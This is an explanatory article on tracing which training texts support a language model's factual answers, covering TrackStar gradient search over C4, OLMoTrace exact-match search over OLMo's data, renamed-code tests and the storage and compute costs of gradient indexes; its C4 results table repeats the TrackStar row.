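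$$\text{token by token:}\quad\sum_t(1-p_t)\,g_t\qquad\qquad\text{TRAK:}\quad(1-\bar p)\sum_t g_t$$

A text might have one easy token, which the model predicts with a probability of 0.99, and one hard token, which it predicts with a probability of 0.1. The correct factors are 0.01 and 0.9, so the hard token should get ninety times the weight of the easy one. TRAK multiplies both by 0.455, the average of the two factors. In a full sentence, it therefore gives predictable pieces, such as the "of" in "the University of", as much weight as the name of the university.

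Applying the factor token by token raised TRAK's MRR from 0.001 to 0.122 and its Recall@10 from 0.001 to 0.194. The two calculations are identical when the loss covers only one token. In FTRACE, the loss covers a hidden name, often a few tokens long. If the small run used those masked examples, much of the drop in TRAK's scores may have come from switching to whole sentences, which would have hurt TRAK even with few distractors.

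This result seems to conflict with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who improved several methods by using log-odds gradients and dropping the factor. On their invented functions without distractors, the change raised TrackStar's average recall from 0.14 to 0.91.

How well the model has learned the texts may explain the difference. In that experiment, the model had nearly memorized the fact documents, so their average factors were below 0.01. Chang and colleagues report average factors between 0.6 and 1.0 for the Wikipedia sentences. Saturation is much milder for these sentences, and removing the factor may mostly add weight to easy words.

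In an appendix, Chang and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with log-odds in a version of TrackStar with the ordinary *R*, and got almost the same MRRs (0.295 and 0.293). This doesn't settle the matter, because they multiplied each token's log-odds gradient by its factor, which turns it back into the gradient of the ordinary loss. The two versions should therefore be equivalent apart from details of the computation. The relevant test would use log-odds gradients without the factor, but with division by length.

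TRAK's two scores show that a method can do fairly well against 300 distractors and fail almost completely in a search of millions of sentences. One example isn't enough to determine how much of the drop comes from the extra distractors, or how far another method's score would drop.

It also doesn't show that small pools rank methods in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues give a small-pool score only for TRAK. BM25 was already well ahead of TRAK in the 2023 test, so the two rank in the same order in both settings.

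Researchers could isolate the effect of pool size by keeping the same 8-billion-parameter model, queries and scores, and ranking each fact's supporting sentences against 300 randomly chosen distractors, then 3,000, and so on up to the full 19.6 million. This would require no new training or gradient computations.

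## Tracing facts through every passage an 8B model was trained on

The Wikipedia sentences were not the model's training data, so a high rank for one of them could not show where the model had learned a fact. In the second half of their study, Chang and colleagues kept the same 8-billion-parameter model and 5,415 queries but searched the model's entire training set, a collection of web text called C4. This full-corpus search covered 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, which they had gone through twice when pretraining the model. TrackStar compared every query with every passage, without first using a word search to narrow the pool.

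Any fact the model learned must have come from this pool. In an example from the slides by Chang and colleagues, the query is "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", and the top result is a passage that describes him as "a French painter born in Paris". The model trained on that passage, but it may have learned the fact from other pages in C4.

The 5,415 queries overrepresent facts that the model knows, because Chang and colleagues limited the number of facts that all three of their model sizes got wrong. The model completes 71% of these prompts correctly, compared with 32.4% across the wider collection of facts.

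C4 is public, but the model is not fully open. Chang and colleagues' list of released materials includes their prompts, the model's outputs and a web viewer for the retrieved passages, but not the model's weights. Other researchers can therefore read TrackStar's results but can't compute gradients for a new query on the same model. They would have to pretrain their own model on C4 or switch to a fully open one. They no longer have to write TrackStar themselves, because Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) introduced a software library in *Bergson* that includes what they describe as the first open-source implementation of TrackStar.

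### Judging support without labels

C4 has no annotations like those in TREx, so Chang and colleagues used another language model to label which passages support a fact. The model is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It takes a passage and the completed query, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", and the passage counts as supporting the fact if the model's score is at least 0.5.

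On MNLI, a standard test of whether one text follows from another, the judge had an F1 score of 0.915 out of 1. MNLI consists of pairs of short texts, so the judge may make more mistakes on long web pages.

False positives could seriously inflate Recall@10, because one wrongly accepted passage among ten is enough for a success. If the judge accepted a random 10% of passages that don't support the fact, a method that returned ten irrelevant passages would succeed on 65% of queries. The actual rate must be much lower, because the plain gradient dot product returned mostly irrelevant passages and had a Recall@10 of only 0.015. Any false positives are more likely to be passages that come close to stating the fact, such as those that contain both names but connect them in some other way.

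### Results on all of C4

The tail-patch column again measures influence, as the average rise in the answer's probability.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

In a search of 365 million passages, TrackStar put a supporting passage in the top ten for about half of the facts, while BM25, a formula from the 1990s, did so for 85%. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. TrackStar did better on influence, as it had on the Wikipedia sentences. Its passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much as BM25's and 3.9 times as much as Gecko's.

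The gradient-based methods also kept their order, with TrackStar first, the cosine second and the dot product last, but the dot product fell much further behind. Dividing by the gradients' lengths raised MRR about fourfold on the Wikipedia sentences, from 0.064 to 0.266, and more than eightyfold on C4, from 0.003 to 0.252. The C4 versions of both methods include the √*V* correction, which the Wikipedia versions in this comparison do not. The dot product probably did so much worse on C4 because the passages there vary so much in length, and long passages tend to have large gradients.

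BM25 has a higher MRR than Gecko on the full pretraining corpus, 0.687 to 0.636, although Gecko led on the Wikipedia sentences, 0.620 to 0.592. With 5,415 queries, the sampling error of each MRR is at most about 0.007, so the choice of facts doesn't explain the change.

Passage length might explain why Gecko lost its lead over BM25 on the full corpus. Gecko represents every text by 768 numbers, whatever its length, so a fact mentioned once on a long web page may barely affect those numbers. BM25 still raises a passage's score for a rare name wherever it occurs, although it reduces the score for length. The judge may also have helped BM25, which is good at finding passages that contain both names, the kind the judge is most likely to accept by mistake. Chang and colleagues did not test either explanation. Gecko's lead on the Wikipedia sentences was fragile anyway, since it disappeared with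 both other sets of prompts.

### What changed besides the number of candidates

BM25 and Gecko scored higher on both MRR and Recall@10 on C4 than on the Wikipedia test, even though C4 has almost nineteen times as many passages as the Wikipedia test had sentences. TrackStar's Recall@10 also rose, from 0.496 to 0.515, but its MRR fell from 0.365 to 0.338. Extra distractors can only push supporting texts down the ranking, so other differences between the two tests must have made the search easier, at least in part.

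The most important difference is probably the supply of supporting texts. In the Wikipedia test, each fact had an average of 2.5 labelled sentences, and a sentence counted only if TREx recorded the fact in its abstract. In C4, any passage the judge accepts counts. For the most common facts, hundreds of thousands of passages contain both names, so a method has many more chances to place one of them near the top.

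C4 passages are also longer and more varied than the Wikipedia sentences. They average about 440 tokens and can have up to 2,048. A longer passage has more room for the fact but also surrounds it with more unrelated text, which is bad for a method that compares gradients for whole passages. The Wikipedia sentences all come from encyclopedia abstracts, while C4 includes fan blogs, family trees, shop listings and spam, so plain statements such as "X is a river in Canada" are probably a smaller share of its text.

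Chang and colleagues also changed *λ*, the setting that fixes how much TrackStar's correction matrix depends on the queries and how much on the candidate texts. In both tests they aimed to reduce the weight of about 1,000 directions typical of the queries. To find the right *λ*, they compared the singular values of the query matrix and the text matrix, which measure how strong the gradients are in each matrix's main directions. If *s*<sub>queries</sub> and *s*<sub>texts</sub> are the 1,000th largest of these values, the rule is

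$$\lambda\,s_{\text{queries}}\approx(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{texts}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{s_{\text{texts}}}{s_{\text{queries}}}\approx\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

Chang and colleagues set *λ* to 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4, which correspond to ratios of 9 and 99. Relative to the queries' statistics, C4's are therefore roughly eleven times as strong as those of the Wikipedia sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute this to longer passages having larger gradients. The figures are rough because they considered only four values of *λ*. They also say the chosen values worked well in practice, so the results may have influenced the choice. If so, TrackStar had a small advantage over BM25 and Gecko, for which they describe no such tuning.

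Tail-patch scores are also hard to compare across the two tests. TrackStar's rose from 0.90 to 2.11 and BM25's from 0.41 to 0.83. This is a little surprising, because the model had already trained on every C4 passage twice and so might have had less left to learn from each one. Perhaps longer passages contain more text that bears on the answer, or perhaps a larger pool gives each method better passages to choose from.

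The score measures what a third pass would add at the end of training, after the two earlier passes. A passage that taught the model a fact near the beginning may add very little by then, which also limits how well the score can identify where the fact came from.

### What TrackStar retrieves when it misses

Chang and colleagues show TrackStar's top passage for each of ten randomly chosen queries. Only one passage states the fact it was retrieved for. It is a celebrity news item that calls Fran Drescher the star of the TV series *Happily Divorced*. But nine of the ten contain at least part of the subject's name. For example, the top passage for the query about Ryan Miller's citizenship is a spam page that opens with a few lines about an ice hockey goalie of that name, then links to a shop selling sports jerseys and moves on to martial arts injuries.

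Often the name in the retrieved passage belongs to someone else. For "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of", with the answer "Paris", the top result is about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec and mentions neither Forest nor Paris. The query about where Alemayehu Shumye died also returned a biography of Alemayehu Mariam. The second result for that query is a reader's comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. A model that had never learned anything about Shumye could learn to associate the first name with the city from texts like this one, and guess correctly.

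Other passages may strengthen the model's expectations about what kind of answer is likely. For example, "English" is a reasonable guess for a person's language when the model has no information about that person. In TrackStar's top tens, 62% of the passages contain at least part of the answer's name. A passage can also show how a relation works. For "Disneyland is named after", the top result states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It contains nothing about Disneyland, but it shows that a place's name can contain the name of the person it was named after, which is enough to get from "Disneyland" to "Disney".

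Some passages give good evidence for a fact without stating it. For the query "Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the following native language", the answer is "Dutch". TrackStar's top result is a family tree page that says he was born in Amsterdam, died in Bergen and had ancestors from the Netherlands. Most readers would conclude that he spoke Dutch, but the passage counts as a miss because it doesn't mention his language.

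Some results are irrelevant. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of", with the answer "Detroit", the top result is a podcast listing about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. Chang and colleagues found relatively few passages this irrelevant, and noticed that the bad results are often long or repetitive. For example, the model wrongly answered that the language of "Présent" is English, and the third result for that answer is a page that keeps repeating a notice that an entry is only available in English and various other languages.

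They suspect that this happens because TrackStar adds up the gradient over a whole passage, so that many weakly relevant statements can produce a high score. Dividing by the gradient's length doesn't solve the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a web page has one sentence that states the fact, with a gradient of length 2 pointing exactly the same way as the query's. The page also has ten unrelated sentences, each with a gradient of length 1 in a different direction, at right angles to the query's and to each other. The cosine for the whole page is

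$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+10\cdot 1^2}}\approx 0.53$$

A page might instead repeat one loosely related sentence whose own cosine with the query is 0.8. If every repetition has the same gradient, the page's cosine is also 0.8, however long it is. The repetitive page then ranks higher, although it never states the fact. Chang and colleagues also suspect saturation, which would lower the scores of the passages that should have ranked higher. Later experiments by Yu and colleagues support both suspicions, though only in small collections of fine-tuning texts.

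The evidence that the name matches and hints show how the model reached its answers is mostly that the explanations sound plausible. Chang and colleagues averaged the tail-patch score over all ten passages for each query, whether or not they supported the fact, so the high average could come mainly from the passages that do state it. Reporting the score separately for each type of passage would show whether training on the GIF article makes "Paris" any more likely as Forest's birthplace. If it doesn't, the article is a search error and not evidence of how the model guesses.

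### Rare and common facts

Chang and colleagues sorted the retrieved passages into four groups: those that state the fact, those that contain both names without stating it, those that contain only one name, and those that contain neither. They also counted partial matches, such as a surname alone. They then compared facts of different frequencies, measured by the number of C4 passages that contain both names.

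For facts with between 100 and 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten results state the fact, and another 40% contain at least part of one of the names. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess when it lacks information about a particular person or place.

Part of this pattern, however, arises because C4 may contain fewer than ten passages that state a given fact. If only five passages contain both names, at most about five can state the fact, and the rest of TrackStar's top ten must be other passages. A partial match in seventh place is therefore weak evidence of guessing. A partial match that ranks above a passage stating the fact would be more informative.

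For facts with at least 10,000 such passages, fewer of the results state the fact or match the names. Scarcity can't explain this, because there are plenty of passages to choose from. Some of the queries for these facts are faulty. One is "City is located in the following country", and the answer in the dataset is "Finland". Its frequency is high because "city" is a common word, and it is unclear how the model should interpret the query.

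Chang and colleagues' other explanation is saturation. The model probably learns very common facts early in training. For example, when the model correctly gives Germany as the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, TrackStar's top result is a note about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model may have learned much earlier that Munich is in Germany.

If saturation were a large problem, TrackStar should do better on facts the model hasn't learned. On the Wikipedia sentences it did slightly better, with an MRR of 0.379 for facts the model gets wrong and 0.358 for facts it gets right. But Gecko, which doesn't use the model, showed a larger gap in the same direction (0.641 and 0.611), so the facts the model gets wrong may just have supporting sentences that are easier to find. Repeating the C4 search with gradients from an earlier checkpoint would test for saturation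 better.

### Tracing wrong answers

The results so far come from tracing the right answer to each query, even when the model gives a different one. Correcting a model's mistake requires tracing the mistake itself, so Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search C4 for the sources of the wrong answers the model gives to 1,592 of the queries.

For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages supports the model's answer. Many of the answers are right. The dataset lists Ricky Gervais's occupation as "comedian" and the model's answer is "actor", but he is both. The dataset places Victoria Park in Australia and the model places it in the United Kingdom, but both countries have a Victoria Park. TrackStar's top result describes the one in London. When Chang and colleagues prepared the wrong answers for release, they removed the clearly ambiguous questions and the outputs that didn't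 answer the question in the expected form. That left only 966, so about 40% of the supposed errors were unsuitable for studying how a model learns something false.

Only 7.1% of the passages retrieved for wrong answers support those answers. Far more match part of a name, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the model's wrong answers are often guesses from partial information. If so, the error would come from many individually true texts, such as pages about other people with the same first name, and there may be no false document to delete.

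But the search can't rule out that C4 contains the false claims. TrackStar finds no supporting passage in its top ten for nearly half of the true answers, even though BM25 finds one in C4 for most of them, so it could easily miss a page that states a false answer. A better way to check would be to search C4 for the wrong answers with BM25, and then use gradients to estimate whether the pages it finds influenced the model.

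## OLMoTrace: exact text search over all of OLMo's training data

Another way to look for an answer's source is to start from the words the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that Ai2 offers for its OLMo models. The tool finds the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them, without using gradients or embeddings.

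For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, more than twenty times as many tokens as C4. Over 99% of this is pretraining text, and the rest comes from later stages of training. In one example, the model answered a competition mathematics problem, and the tool traced a step in the answer to the post-training data. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the tool took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and retrieve the documents.

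### A sorted index of every suffix

The tool is fast because it uses infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built around a data structure called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the word "banana" as an example. In alphabetical order, its suffixes are:

| Suffix | Starts at letter |
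|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The suffix array is the second column. All the suffixes that begin with "an" are next to each other, so finding the first and last of them shows how often "an" occurs (twice) and where. You can find them the way you would look up a word in a dictionary, by opening the list in the middle, deciding which half to keep, and repeating.

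Infini-gram does this with tokens instead of letters. Even with 4.6 trillion entries, about 42 halvings are enough. The index takes 7 bytes per token and stays on disk, and the search needs no GPU. In an example from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, the engine took less than a millisecond to count 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace has a harder task, because it has to find which parts of an answer occur in the corpus. A single search from each starting point finds the longest match, without trying longer and longer phrases. For example, "anb" isn't in the table, but it would belong between "anana" and "banana". Because the table is sorted, the longest prefix of "anb" that occurs in the text must be at the start of one of these two neighbours. "Anana" shares its first two letters with "anb" and "banana" shares none,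 so the longest match is "an".

### From an answer to a list of documents

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. For each token in the answer, find the longest span that starts there and occurs in the training data. Discard spans that lie inside other spans. A span can't continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the spans made of the rarest tokens.
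3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span. If more than ten contain it, choose ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlighted passage, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Order the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the full answer as the query.

For step 2, the tool multiplies together the frequencies *p(t)* of the tokens in a span, measured over the training data, and keeps the *K* spans with the lowest products. If the answer has *L* tokens, then

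$$P(\text{span})=\prod_{t\in\text{span}}p(t)\qquad\qquad K=\lceil 0.05\,L\rceil$$

An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 spans.

As an invented example, take the sentence "Carleton College was founded in 1866 in Northfield, Minnesota." Treat each word as one token, ignore punctuation, and suppose that the training data contains parts of the sentence but not all of it. Suppose also that "Carleton" and "Northfield" each make up one in 10 million words, "1866" one in a million, "Minnesota" one in 100,000, "College" and "founded" one in 10,000, "was" one in 200 and "in" one in 100. Step 1 might leave four spans:

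| Span | Words | Product of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Carleton College was founded in | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| College was founded in 1866 | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| was founded in 1866 in | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| 1866 in Northfield, Minnesota. | 4 | 1 × 10<sup>−20</sup> |

If this sentence is the whole answer, the tool keeps only the last span, which is the shortest but has the rarest words. The document containing that span could be a family history of someone born in 1866 in Northfield, with nothing about the college.

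In a longer answer, OLMoTrace might keep more of these spans. If it keeps the three with the lowest products, step 4 merges them and highlights the entire sentence, although no document contains the words "Carleton College was founded in 1866". Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, noticed this when they rebuilt the tool. Their version, SimpleTrace, merges spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

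The search is much more useful when one span contains the whole fact. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool found those exact words in the training data. Every matching document therefore mentions the building, the event and the year. The user can usually open the original web page to check whether it is reliable and whether the surrounding text changes the meaning.

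### What the relevance scores measure

Liu and colleagues evaluated the tool on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. A human expert scored the top five documents for each answer from 0 to 3. The scoring guide uses breast cancer symptoms as its example. A text about heart attack symptoms scores 0, one about cancer in general scores 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment scores 2, and one about a symptom of breast cancer scores 3.

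They then gave GPT-4o a similar guide and had it score the same results. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, so they used GPT-4o as the judge while adjusting the tool's settings.

| Version of the tool | Judge | First document | Top five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

In the final version, 63% of first documents scored 2 or 3. The final score of 1.82 comes only from the model judge, and the correlation of 0.73 was measured on the early version. The final score may also be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues used the same judge's scores to choose the settings.

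These scores measure whether a document is on topic, not whether it supports a fact. A page that gives the wrong founding date for Carleton could score 3, and a page about something else that mentions the right date in passing could score 0.

They don't measure influence either. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. They justify the method partly by assuming that texts that share words with an answer are likely to have influenced it, but they don't test that assumption. BM25's low tail-patch score on C4 suggests that shared words are at best a rough guide to influence.

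### What exact matching misses

Barmina and colleagues gave SimpleTrace and their copy of OLMoTrace 192 passages taken directly from training corpora, and both tools found the source of every one. But exact text search can miss a training document that states a fact in different words from the model's.

Small differences prevent a match. The Space Needle span contains "World Fair", so it doesn't match a page that has "World's Fair". Matching is also case-sensitive, and an alias such as "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy" prevents a match too. A paraphrase may share nothing with the answer except a name.

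Facts split across sentences cause a different problem. If a model writes, "Marie Curie was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw," the second sentence can match pages about any woman born in Warsaw. BM25 would probably rank a page about Curie higher, but only if it was among the ten pages the tool picked at random.

In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) show that the matches can be misleading. They asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from working with trauma victims. The model listed "anxiety, depression, burnout" among the symptoms. OLMoTrace found similar lists in documents about perfectionism and doctors' mental health, and matched another part of the sentence to a text about nicotine and caffeine.

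Their own system, InfiniSearch, has a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue", then searches for documents that contain combinations of them. They split the model's paragraph into eleven claims, searched for each, and ranked the results together with OLMoTrace's documents. OLMoTrace's best document ranked 84.5th on average and never higher than 46th. The test covered only one question, and the ranking came from the same model that InfiniSearch normally uses to order its results.

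A larger test, which didn't use OLMoTrace, gives some idea of how much exact wording matters. Ruckdeschel and colleagues took 301 queries with known relevant documents and measured how many of those documents contained at least one search term. On average, 69.6% contained a key term from the query, and 85.0% contained either a key term or a suggested term. OLMoTrace would probably find fewer of these documents, because it looks for whole phrases from the answer.

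Exact matching can also return text that has no connection to the fact. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes asking an Olmo 3 model for his conference biography. The output included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. One of OLMoTrace's top matches was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a text about Matt Hall. None of the documents Willison saw were about him, so they did not help explain where the false claims came from.

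Short matches like this are common. When Barmina and colleagues looked up sentences that didn't occur in full in the training data, the longest matching spans still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens.

### A test on renamed code

The best measurements of how changed names affect OLMoTrace come from computer code. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets and tested whether OLMoTrace could find the snippet each fragment came from. To imitate a model that adapts code to a new task, they gave each word that was longer than three characters and occurred more than twice in a fragment a 20% chance of being renamed to a random string.

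They compared OLMoTrace with their own system, HybridSourceTracker, which uses embeddings to select 100 candidates and then compares many short, overlapping pieces of code. Changing one name therefore affects only the pieces that contain it. The table shows MRR on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
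| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Gurioli and colleagues attribute the gap to renaming, which breaks matches into short spans that occur in many other snippets. Longer fragments still help OLMoTrace, presumably because some long or unusual spans survive, but they help the other system much more.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because Gurioli and colleagues describe the OLMoTrace queries as renamed, while HybridSourceTracker's scores come from a run that renamed only half of the fragments. This difference probably explains little of the gap in scores, since HybridSourceTracker's average MRR fell by only 4 points when the chance of renaming rose from 10% to 60%. The lack of OLMoTrace scores for unmodified fragments is a bigger problem, because those scores would show how much of the loss comes from renaming and how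 much from steps such as the filter for rare spans.

A 7-token fragment can hardly contain the same word three times, so almost none of the fragments of that length had changed names. OLMoTrace still scored only 26.1 on them, which suggests that a short exact match often fails to identify a source even among 100,000 texts.

Aliases in prose are similar to renamed variables, but paraphrases also change grammar and word order, which should make exact matching harder. However, a well-known fact may be worded in so many ways that one of them matches the answer. The code test can't show which effect is larger.

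### Later models and fact-tracing benchmarks

Willison's test shows that OLMoTrace also works with Olmo 3. However, as of June 2026, infini-gram's public list of indexes includes OLMo 2 but not Olmo 3, so researchers can't run their own searches on an Olmo 3 index through that service. Barmina and colleagues built an index of Olmo 3's pretraining data, which takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 CPU-hours to build. They also had to write their own tracing code. Liu and colleagues call the core of OLMoTrace open source, but Barmina and colleagues say the released code only gives access to the infini-gram search engine.

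No published study appears to have scored OLMoTrace or infini-gram on a fact-tracing benchmark, for either OLMo or Pythia with the Pile. The FTRACE-style comparison in *DATE-LM* includes BM25 and several gradient-based methods but no exact text search. Ruckdeschel and colleagues state that no retrieval benchmark exists for a corpus of this size.

The closest evidence for the Pile comes from *Infini-gram*, in which Liu and colleagues used the index to predict the next token of a text. They found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the Pile and checked which token usually follows it. This predicted 47% of tokens correctly. The method worked well for common phrases but not for recalling facts, probably because the matching run contains too little context. For "Carleton College is located in the following country:", the longest match might be only "is located in the following country:",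 which leaves out the college.

Researchers could run a proper test with existing indexes. Infini-gram's public service includes the Pile and a version of C4 with about as many documents as Chang and colleagues searched. Researchers could search it for the same facts and use the same judge. They would have to choose the search terms carefully, because few web pages contain the wording of a benchmark prompt. Infini-gram can also search for two names within a set distance of each other, which avoids this problem but also returns passages that contain both names without stating the fact.

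## Gradient tracing over part of a pretraining corpus

Infini-gram can index trillions of tokens because each one takes only 7 bytes. A gradient-based search needs a gradient for every text, which takes far more storage and a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues searched all of C4 this way, but most researchers who trace pretrained models search only part of the training data. They either sample texts at random or pick out likely ones with a method that takes less computation. Their pools range from 10,000 texts to over 10 million, which is far more than 300 distractors but still a small part of what the models trained on.

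### The cost of searching everything

TrackStar keeps 65,536 numbers for each text, at 4 bytes per number. For the 365 million passages in C4, that comes to

$$365{,}000{,}000\times 65{,}536\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 9.6\times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}\approx 87\ \text{tebibytes}$$

Liu and colleagues count 3.16 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data, so the same index for this data would take about 750 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The pretraining text takes only about 22 terabytes, going by the sizes in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. OLMo 2's documents are also more than three times as long as C4's passages on average, so cutting them into pieces of the same length as C4's would raise the index's size to about 2,500 tebibytes.

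Someone also has to compute the gradients. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, did this for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and processed 4,696 tokens per second on one A100 GPU. They put the price of such a GPU at about $4 an hour and that of a terabyte of storage at about $0.03 an hour. These figures give a rough idea of what an index would cost for a model of that size:

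| | C4 | OLMo 2's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 160 billion | 4.6 trillion |
| Time to compute the gradients | 9,500 GPU-hours | 270,000 GPU-hours |
| Cost of computing them once | $38,000 | $1.1 million |
| Cost of storing them for a year | $25,000 | $220,000 |

Storage is the easier of the two requirements to reduce. TrackStar's index holds sixteen 64 × 64 tables for each text. *LoRIF* describes how to approximate such a table by multiplying one column by one row, which requires storing 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Applied to TrackStar's tables, this would shrink the C4 index from 87 tebibytes to under 3. *LoRIF* found it better to use most of the saved space for larger tables, which make the scores more accurate. Its largest run covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model.

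Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, go further and keep only the sign of each compressed number, plus a few scaling factors. This shrinks a gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to less than 16 kilobytes. At that size, storing a gradient for every text would take about 6 terabytes for C4 and 51 for OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. On fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, they checked how closely the compressed gradients reproduce the rankings from uncompressed ones. Both methods still require computing a gradient for every text.

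### Filtering the corpus or scanning a sample

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried both ways of searching less text, using EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They estimated that computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query.

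The filter selects the 10,000 training sequences that score highest against the query under a variant of BM25 that ignores how often a word occurs in a sequence. The part of the formula that normally depends on the count becomes (1.5 + 1)/(1.5 + 1) = 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so a sequence's score is the sum of the rarity weights of the query words it contains.

Grosse and colleagues' other approach is to scan a large, unfiltered sample for many queries at once. A training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so they can compute it once, compare it with every query and discard it. Keeping the query gradients in memory is difficult because each is about as large as the part of the model being studied. They compress these gradients with an approximation like the one in *LoRIF*, but with 32 columns and rows for each table. This lets them hold hundreds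 of queries in memory and changes the scores very little. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

They also estimated how large a random sample has to be to do as well as the filter. For most queries, scanning about 5 million random sequences would turn up ten that are as influential as the filter's best ten. With the filter, only 10,000 sequences have to be scanned, which makes the search about 500 times as efficient by this measure. But the sample's ten may be completely different from the filter's ten, and the comparison doesn't show how many influential sequences the filter discards.

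### Rare facts and small samples

A random sample is likely to miss the source of a rare fact. Suppose *n* documents in the corpus support a fact and a study samples a share *f* of the corpus. Each document has a probability of 1 − *f* of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-f)^n$$

The table shows this chance for a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, which is 1.6% of C4 but only 0.05% of OLMo 2's training data. The last column shows the chance for a 10% sample.

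| Supporting documents in the corpus | 2.5 billion tokens of OLMo 2's data | 2.5 billion tokens of C4 | 10% of any corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 15% | 65% |
| 100 | 5% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 42% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If ten documents support a fact, a study would have to sample 26% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For OLMo 2, that is about 1.2 trillion tokens.

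In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens to trace two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They drew 5 million documents of 512 tokens from the models' own pretraining data, taking several from each training batch so that the sample would resemble the whole. They then used EK-FAC to rank all 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

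The factual questions ranged from the height of the tallest mountain to the year the Beinecke Library opened. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, using keywords and a third, larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. They found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. They attribute the difference to the larger model's questions, which were more obscure.

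When the answer is missing from the top 500, it is hard to know why. The method may have ranked a document that states it too low, or the sample may not have contained such a document. The model may also have answered wrongly, since Ruis and colleagues chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. They traced what the model wrote, and a text that states the true answer is unlikely to rank highly as a source of a false one.

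Ruis and colleagues have evidence that sampling is a bigger problem for facts than for reasoning. A document that influenced one slope calculation usually influenced the others too, so a random sample contains plenty of useful examples. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and the top documents' influence varied much more between factual questions than between reasoning questions. They conclude that it is "more up to chance" whether the sample includes the highly influential documents for a fact.

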